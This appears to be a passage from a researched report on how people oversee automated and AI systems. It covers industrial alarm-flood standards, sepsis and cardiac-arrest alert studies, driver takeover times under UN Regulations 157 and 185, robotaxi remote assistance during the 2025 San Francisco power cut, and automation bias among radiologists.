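The process industries have dealt with unreliable and excessive alarms for decades. Their international standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), which covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from separate safety systems. It builds on the American standard ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191, a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, is older than both. It has no legal force, but engineers and regulators use it widely.

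According to the IEC, the main function of an alarm system is to notify operators of abnormal conditions or malfunctions and to support their response. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a condition that requires a timely response. A message that calls for no action is not an alarm, though it may still belong on a display or in a log.

Engineers apply this definition in a review called rationalisation. For each proposed alarm, they record the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the operator's action and the time available for it. "Model confidence below 70%" would fail the review at the tank because the operator would not know what to do in response. A better alarm would sound when the camera estimate and the float gauge differ by more than 5 cm during a transfer. Engineers would record the operator's action as stopping the pump, shutting the inlet valve and reading the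 level at the tank, and would work out the time available from the same kind of time budget as for the reactor operator.

The standard also distinguishes alarm states, such as unacknowledged, acknowledged and returned to normal. An operator can acknowledge an alarm while the liquid is still rising, so the alarm should stay visible until the level is back to normal. Critical alarms can go into a class that IEC calls "highly managed", which has stricter rules for training, testing and records. Other standards limit how much risk reduction a plant may claim for the response to an alarm.

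EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 give figures for how many alarms one person can handle. An average of one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and ISA-18.2 treats about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. These figures are targets for judging an alarm system, not legal limits. The single monitor in the worked example, with an alarm every eight and a half minutes, would exceed the lower figure even without alarms from the plant's other equipment.

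Alarms can arrive in floods even when their average rate is manageable. Suppose one person is responsible for 40 mobile robots, and each robot calls for help once in an eight-hour shift. That averages one call every 12 minutes. But the robots run the same model, so low sun through the warehouse windows might make them all call within a few minutes.

The draft European standard has headings on overload and on notifications that the deployer sets up, but they give no alarm rate. Until the final text gives one, the process-industry figures are a reasonable starting point for AI systems. However, a person may need longer to judge whether a model is wrong than to respond to a familiar high-level alarm.

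### The flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, which used conventional automation. A thunderstorm that morning had upset several units, and the operators spent about five hours trying to steady them. During that time, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Liquid could not leave a vessel by the normal route, so it filled the vessel and eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

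In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood. The alarm priorities gave them little help in choosing which to handle first, because the system displayed 87% of its alarms as high priority, compared with the roughly 5% that EEMUA 191 recommends.

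HSE attributes the poor response partly to the excessive number of alarms and to control displays that gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have exposed the false valve indication, while the individual alarms mostly signalled its consequences. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators therefore need a simple fallback for alarm floods, which is to shut the unit down if they cannot find the cause within a set time.

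IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concludes that plants should document the response to each alarm and limit the total to what the operator can effectively monitor. Designers can also group alarms that share a cause, or suppress those expected in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has just stopped. These measures are especially important for an AI system that controls many valves, because one wrong estimate can disturb all of them at once.

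### AI alerts in hospitals

The best field evidence on alarms that use machine learning comes from hospitals. These alarms warn that a patient is deteriorating, not that an AI system is failing. But hospital staff, like people who oversee AI systems, have to find a few real cases among many alerts.

The Epic Sepsis Model updates each patient's risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 American hospitals were using its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

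| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't copy another's threshold.

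These figures count each patient once, but staff receive repeated alerts for the same patient. Counting every score above the threshold, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. The second version still outperformed the first at every site. Its first warning typically came 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which generally leaves enough time to act if staff take the warning seriously.

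Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, but note that this cannot make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the same model in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, where staff did not see its alerts. There were 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions. They then simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. An early false alert often muted a later true one, and the model's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

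The preprint covers one regional network and a version of the model not tuned to that network's patients, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings, but the mechanism would apply to any muted alarm. A safer rule would let a muted alarm sound again when the score rises well above the level that first triggered it.

Whether staff act on alerts is a separate question from whether the alerts are right. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, studied a Korean hospital's system for predicting cardiac arrest from four vital signs. It raised alerts in 2,906 of 35,627 admissions to general wards. Staff could decide how to respond, and they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of these cases. On the ward, 1.58% of patients with alerts (about 46 people) and 0.07% of those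 without (about 23) had a cardiac arrest, so the system had raised no alert for roughly a third of the patients who had one.

Cardiac arrests were about half as common when staff responded to the alert (1.06%) as when they did not (2.07%). This is weak evidence that responding saved lives, because patients were not randomly assigned, and those whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond may have counted as cases without a response. Some of the researchers worked for the system's maker.

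*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use. Care generally became faster or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of the four was a randomised trial. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, cites a more favourable analysis of 22 emergency-department studies, which associated sepsis alerts with 19% lower mortality. That figure may include alerts that do not use AI, and an association does not show that the alerts caused the difference.

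Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert, and what they do with it, as on the model's accuracy. In the largest study they reviewed, which covered 19 American hospitals, specialist nurses at a remote centre checked the alerts first and contacted the ward only when necessary. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that did not yet have the system, after adjustment for differences between patients. The nurses kept most false alarms away from the ward staff, so the staff could treat a call as worth answering. This arrangement suits a ward, where a warning may come hours ahead. In a reactor with 12 minutes to spare, a first review would use up some of the time the operator has to respond.

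## Taking back control of a vehicle

An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions and issues a transition demand when it needs a person to take over. On a motorway, that person may have to take over within seconds. The person who must be ready to respond is called the fallback user, or the user-in-charge in British law. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government report, the user-in-charge does not have to monitor the road while the system is driving. They may have been reading for half an hour when the demand comes, whereas drivers supervising an assistance system such as Autopilot must keep watching the road.

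### One handover from start to finish

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the driver reads the news on the car's screen. The road ahead is under repair and the lane markings have gone. The handover has six stages:

1. The system recognises that it will soon be unable to continue, and issues a transition demand.
2. The driver notices the demand and looks up.
3. The driver's hands go to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
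4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car has asked for help.
5. The driver takes control and the system switches off.
6. The driver's steering and speed settle down.

A driver can begin stage 5 before completing stage 4. People can grab the wheel almost by reflex, and may then be driving before they know what is around the car. The system keeps driving until the driver takes over, so a hasty takeover can be less safe than a slow one.

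The first stage depends entirely on the system. If it misinterprets the road with high confidence, it will not request a takeover, so the rules must assign responsibility for such errors to the system.

### The times in UN Regulation 157

The first international rules for such systems cover automated lane keeping on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. They came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h. Carmakers have not reached that speed. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, one of the few approved systems, reached 95 km/h in Germany in 2025.

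The regulation requires the active system to manage all situations, including failures. It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. For a planned event, the system must demand that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

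The table shows what happens to the example car when nobody answers a demand, assuming that the car holds its speed for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit for this kind of stop.

| Seconds since the demand | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A visual signal, with sound or vibration; the car's screen stops showing the news | 0 m |
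| 4 at the latest | The demand escalates and must include vibration while the car is moving | 144 m |
| 10 at the earliest | The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 | The car comes to a standstill | 524 m |

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a vehicle travels 361 m in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² adds v²/2a = 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m.

The car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over, and the system must keep driving safely during that time, though it may slow down. It may start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of braking or of the system's main control unit, so the driver may then get less than 10 seconds. Once the manoeuvre has stopped the car, the driver can't use the system again until the vehicle is restarted.

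The handover cannot be the main protection because a car may reach an obstacle in its lane before the minimum notice has run out. If the sensors detect the obstacle 250 m ahead, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in 6.9 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in about 130 m. If gentler braking cannot avoid a collision, the regulation provides for an emergency manoeuvre, which the system carries out without waiting for the driver.

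The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available to take over. The system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. When it deems the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after showing both signs, 30 seconds could pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand, 10 before braking and 9 before the car stopped. In those 64 seconds, a car starting at 130 km/h would cover about 2.1 km. This delay is tolerable only because the automated system is supposed to drive competently throughout.

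The driver can end the handover by taking hold of the wheel, but the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by using the controls, under conditions meant to prevent an accidental takeover. After the system switches off, the car may keep giving some steering support and reduce it gradually, and emergency braking must stay on. These provisions are needed because people do not return to normal driving the moment they touch the wheel.

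### How long drivers take to respond

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulated automated car at 70 mph (113 km/h). The drivers took back control in non-emergencies, both after watching the road and after reading. The median time to take back control was about 4.5 seconds after watching the road and 6 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds after watching the road and from 3 to 21 seconds after reading.

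Those drivers could take as long as they liked, which is one reason their times are longer than in most experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, which together reported 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and after practising a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Regulation 157 requires the car's own screens to go blank at a transition demand, but a driver holding a phone still has to put it down.

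The 2.7-second figure is easy to misuse because it partly reflects the time limits in the studies. Many of them put an obstacle in front of the car a few seconds after the request, and people who have to swerve within 7 seconds will mostly respond in that time. The figure is also an average of averages, so it hides the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. A designer who allows drivers to read should therefore expect the slowest response times to increase by more than the average.

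An invented distribution illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the median is 6 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards long times, with about one driver in six taking longer than 9 seconds. Roughly one driver in ten would then need more than 10 seconds. To include 99.5% of drivers, the standard the tank operator had to meet earlier, the car would have to allow 17 seconds, during which it would travel 614 m at 130 km/h. Regulation 157 covers the slowest tenth of drivers by having the car stop itself, so safety depends more on that manoeuvre than on the drivers.

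Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators. In *Transition to Manual: Comparing Simulator with On-Road Control Transitions* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people using a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. The road drivers generally took control sooner, but the patterns in the two settings were strongly correlated. This supports using simulators to compare designs, but not to predict exact times. The road sample was also small, and its drivers had to supervise the system, so their results are a poor guide to how somebody absorbed in a film would respond.

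### How long they take to drive well

When drivers take back control of a vehicle, returning their hands to the controls is the quickest step. *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016) showed this in a simulator experiment with 79 people. Some wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video before the takeover, while a control group had no other task. The groups put their hands back on the wheel equally fast, but those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8 to 9 cm further from the centre of the lane on average. This error is small on an empty road, but it suggests that these drivers had their hands on the wheel before they fully understood the situation.

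Understanding the traffic takes longer still. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated scenes of a three-lane road for 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Placement stopped improving once the scenes lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch, so a driver who is also reaching for the wheel might need more time.

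On real roads, people do not reliably look ahead after a request to take back control. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), 30 people rode in a car that seemed automated but had a hidden human driver. When the request came, they tended to look at the instrument panel, where the message was. Their attention to the road took more than 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving. A designer could reduce this distraction by showing the request close to the driver's view of the road.

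Steering takes the longest to recover. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. During that time, they controlled the car better if the automation had switched off at regular, predictable intervals than if it had switched off because they had looked away.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
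|---|---|---|
| Taking control, mean across studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Taking control after reading, without urgency (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6 s | 217 m |
| Knowing where the other cars are (Lu and colleagues) | 7 to 12 s | 250 to 430 m |
| Looking at the road as much as in manual driving (Pipkorn and colleagues) | More than 15 s | More than 540 m |
| Steering steadily (Merat and colleagues) | 35 to 40 s | 1,260 to 1,440 m |

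The studies used different vehicles, speeds and tasks, so the rows are not successive stages of one handover. They do give an order of magnitude, and the first and last rows differ by more than a factor of ten. The time budget for an intervention should come from the row that matches the action required. Braking gently in a clear lane may need only the first few seconds. To merge into faster traffic at the roadworks, the driver must know how fast the other cars are approaching, and 10 seconds may well be too short for that, even if the driver responds to the demand at once.

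Manufacturers can use this evidence without waiting for better sensors. A car that receives the location of roadworks from a map or from other vehicles can treat them as a planned event and issue the takeover request a minute earlier. It can also slow down before the handover, as the regulation permits.

### UN Regulation 185

The newer regulation covers automated driving in general, including vehicles with nobody at the wheel. The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel global technical regulation for countries with other approval systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles within the regulation's scope. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

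Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a longer timetable. The notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027.

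The regulation sorts automated driving features by whether they need a fallback user. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary from a vehicle cybersecurity company, describes the two types:

- ADSF-1 features need a fallback user to resume control on request. The system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, so that nobody is left unsure who is driving.
- ADSF-2 features work without a fallback user.

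An ADSF-1 vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if no fallback user is available or the user does not respond. This is the new name for the end of the sequence that Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the text also refers to whether a person is looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Gaze has the same limits as evidence here as in driver assistance.

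The text changed until shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the June version amended the fallback requirements and the data recording specifications. It also reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described the regulation as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

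This approach suits handovers because a city shuttle and a motorway lorry need different amounts of notice, and a manufacturer can justify a time for each. However, a manufacturer could support a short notice period with an average takeover time from a simulator. An authority should instead ask for the slowest takeover times, measured in the vehicle itself, and for evidence of how people drive in the minute after they take over.

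Guidance on such questions is still in draft. The working party has submitted it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation will probably take effect first. One proposal for the guidance says the rules specify when a mitigated risk condition is required but not how the vehicle reaches it. The expected result is a vehicle at a complete stop with its parking brake on, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. This result does not ensure that the vehicle has stopped in a safe place.

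SAE International, the engineering body that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, has asked for another correction. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it wants the guidance to require both types of feature to aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, once the vehicle has left its intended operating conditions. SAE is right, because if a fallback user's presence excused a car from this requirement, the car would be least prepared when that user had fallen ill or asleep.

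China has made a similar choice in its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists the standard's publication date as 30 July 2026 and says it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a fallback user fails to take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

### Help from a remote centre

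A vehicle without a fallback user may still get help from a person in an operations centre who watches its camera feeds. In remote driving, this person steers and brakes the vehicle. In remote assistance, the person gives the vehicle information or advice while the automated system continues to drive.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, allows remote intervention but not remote driving. Under the definition quoted by DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, a "remote intervention operator" may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator where it is safe to do so, but "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". The manufacturer must also describe the conditions under which the vehicle sends a request.

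Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, describes how remote workers assist its vehicles in *Fleet Response* (2024). When a situation is ambiguous, such as when cones might close a lane, the vehicle can send a question to a remote worker, who can answer or suggest a path. The vehicle uses the response as one more input and stays in control, so it can reject a suggestion that would take it into another car.

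That protection does not catch everything. In January 2024, a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, as Brad Templeton reported in *Forbes* that March. A moped rider braked and fell, apparently without being hurt. Here the AI system failed to catch a human error, which reverses the usual roles in oversight.

Delay would limit what remote staff could do even if the rules were looser. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that the typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. On the slower connection, sending the picture to the worker and the command back takes half a second. If the worker needs another second to react, a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m before it receives the command. Remote staff therefore cannot be relied on to prevent a collision with a pedestrian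 who steps into the road. They are better suited to helping a vehicle that has already stopped, or can safely stop and wait.

A vehicle waiting for an answer can still block a fire engine, so response time matters, and it depends on staffing. Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars were in remote assistance sessions 2% to 4% of the time and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 of them. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% (15 × 0.02) and 80% (20 × 0.04) of the time. Waymo's letter gives about 70 assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles each. If every vehicle were on the road, the assistants could keep up only if vehicles needed them less than 1/43, or 2.3%, of the time.

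These averages do not account for surges in requests. A storm, a software fault or a citywide event can affect hundreds of vehicles at once, just as low sun made all the warehouse robots request help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity at its peak. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Reuters and CNBC reported that Waymo vehicles stood still at junctions and in traffic, some with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

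*Autonomously Navigating the Real World*, which Waymo published three days after the power cut, explains what happened. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this by themselves, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo said its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The cut also caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and some vehicles waited long enough to add to the congestion.

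The vehicles' software and the confirmation procedure both worked as designed, and the overload occurred because too many vehicles needed confirmation at once. Suppose, for example, that 600 vehicles each send one request within five minutes, 20 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so after five minutes they have answered 200 and 400 vehicles are still waiting. The last of these gets an answer 10 minutes later. Any further requests during that time, such as from a vehicle reaching another dark junction, make the wait longer.

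Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that most of its vehicles could handle a dark signal. The figure is not a success rate for the oversight arrangement, because Waymo's account omits how many requests went unanswered and for how long. News reports and videos show that vehicles blocked roads, but not how many.

Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. Its main remedy was to tell vehicles about a power cut so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the queue by leaving more decisions to the AI system, and it removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had introduced it. That may well be safer, since a check that arrives after 10 minutes protects nobody and an abandoned junction is also dangerous. But Waymo then needs separate evidence that its vehicles cross dark junctions safely without confirmation.

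More staff would also have helped, though few companies will pay hundreds of people to wait for an event that happens once in several years. Operators can prepare more cheaply by deciding in advance which requests come first, such as those from vehicles blocking an emergency route, and by limiting the number of vehicles on the road when the queue passes a set length. They can test these measures by sending a simulated burst of requests to a normal shift. The test should include poor connections, because a long power cut can also take down mobile phone masts, and a vehicle that can't reach the centre has to finish the manoeuvre alone.

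## Checking AI recommendations before they are acted on

The remote worker who confirms that a Waymo vehicle may cross a dark junction is an approver, because the vehicle waits for the answer. Most of the evidence on approvers comes from medicine. An AI system marks a suspicious area on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts or rejects the suggestion before anyone treats the patient. The doctor is unusually well placed to catch errors, being an expert who rarely has to decide within seconds and can usually see the image on the same screen as the suggestion.

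### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define a commission error as following a wrong recommendation and an omission error as failing to notice a problem that the system did not detect. A radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an omission error by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing.

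An approver sees only what the system proposes, so approval protects mainly against commission errors. To avoid an omission error, a doctor, for example, has to find the problem in material that the software has passed as normal.

Some workflows give people no chance to catch cases that the AI system misses. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested one in which ophthalmologists look only at the eye images that the system flags. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases found, fell significantly for two of the three diseases. A more cautious threshold for flagging images recovered part of the loss for diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered little, even though ophthalmologists had many more images to review.

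Both errors predate machine learning. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a conventional program's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and another in which faulty alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors.

### Following a wrong recommendation

The best-known experiment with purported AI advice is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating beside each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

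| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so right suggestions may account for part of the gap by helping the readers. The researchers also supplied the suggestions themselves, presenting them as the output of a new AI product, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The experiment is still good evidence that expertise and a full view of the image don't stop people from following bad advice. In a more recent experiment from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

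Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital tested a working AI system that helps clinicians judge from knee MRI scans whether a ligament has ruptured. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined the same 200 scans twice, at least two weeks apart. Half the clinicians had AI help the first time and the other half had it the second time, which separates the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it.

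The clinicians made 290 errors in their 8,000 AI-assisted readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers counted these 132 errors as automation bias. In another 833 readings, a correct AI diagnosis led the clinician to fix an error they had made without it.

| AI diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
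|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

In the second row, which is the one that matters for oversight, clinicians caught about two in three of the AI's errors. They would have done better on those scans without seeing its diagnosis. Some of the 132 changes of mind may have happened because people do not always judge a difficult scan the same way twice. But when the AI was right, clinicians who had been right on their own almost never switched to a wrong answer.

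Specialists were misled less often than others, about 1.6 times each in 200 scans, compared with 4.5 times for orthopaedic doctors without sports medicine training. The AI also corrected those doctors most often, 36 times each. A hospital therefore cannot avoid automation bias by giving the tool only to specialists, because they need it least.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, will achieve little if each of them believes they are not susceptible to it.

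### Missing what the system did not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested omission errors with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers included 14 cancers that the software missed. Median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

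In functional safety terms, a reader who finds 39% of the cancers the software misses has a probability of failure on demand of 0.61 and a risk reduction factor of 1.6. When the same readers worked without the software, their risk reduction factor for the same cancers was about 3.4.

An eye tracker showed that the readers' gaze paused less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This reduction of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole loss. Some readers probably looked straight at the cancer and took the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless.

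The software's false alarms did less damage. On the 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked, readers correctly saw no cancer in 39% of readings with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set their thresholds mainly to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. However, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

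This was a small pilot, and all the readers worked without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of using AI. Cancer was also far more common among the 60 women, 40 of whom had it, than in ordinary screening. Vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the rate in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that people miss more cancers as cancers become rarer. Readers might therefore do even worse with unmarked mammograms in practice, since nearly all of those are normal.

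*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, found that radiologists were better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without when they used AI. The experiment used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published it, says the software helped radiologists give more of their attention to suspicious areas. This result is compatible with the earlier one because drawing attention to a marked area helps when the cancer is there but can hurt when it is elsewhere. The average effect therefore depends on how often the software is right.

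### People and AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

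People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an approver does (g = −0.27). The combination did better than both people alone and the AI alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

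Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The paper's proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews would therefore also be bad at spotting the AI's mistakes about them.

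This result is awkward for safety designers, because companies tend to introduce AI where it performs better than their staff. It does not prove that the person should be removed, because the averages count all errors equally. A reviewer who rejects ten correct recommendations but catches one that would have killed somebody may be well worth having. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting the AI's errors as one standard of effective oversight, and having the person and the AI together outperform either alone as a more demanding one. An approver in a safety function has to meet at least the first standard, and overall accuracy does not show whether they do.

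### Why the screening trials went well

Large trials of AI in breast screening have had much better results than the experiments suggest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and radiologists could see the software's marks on suspicious cases. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in January 2026, also showed no increase in interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group.

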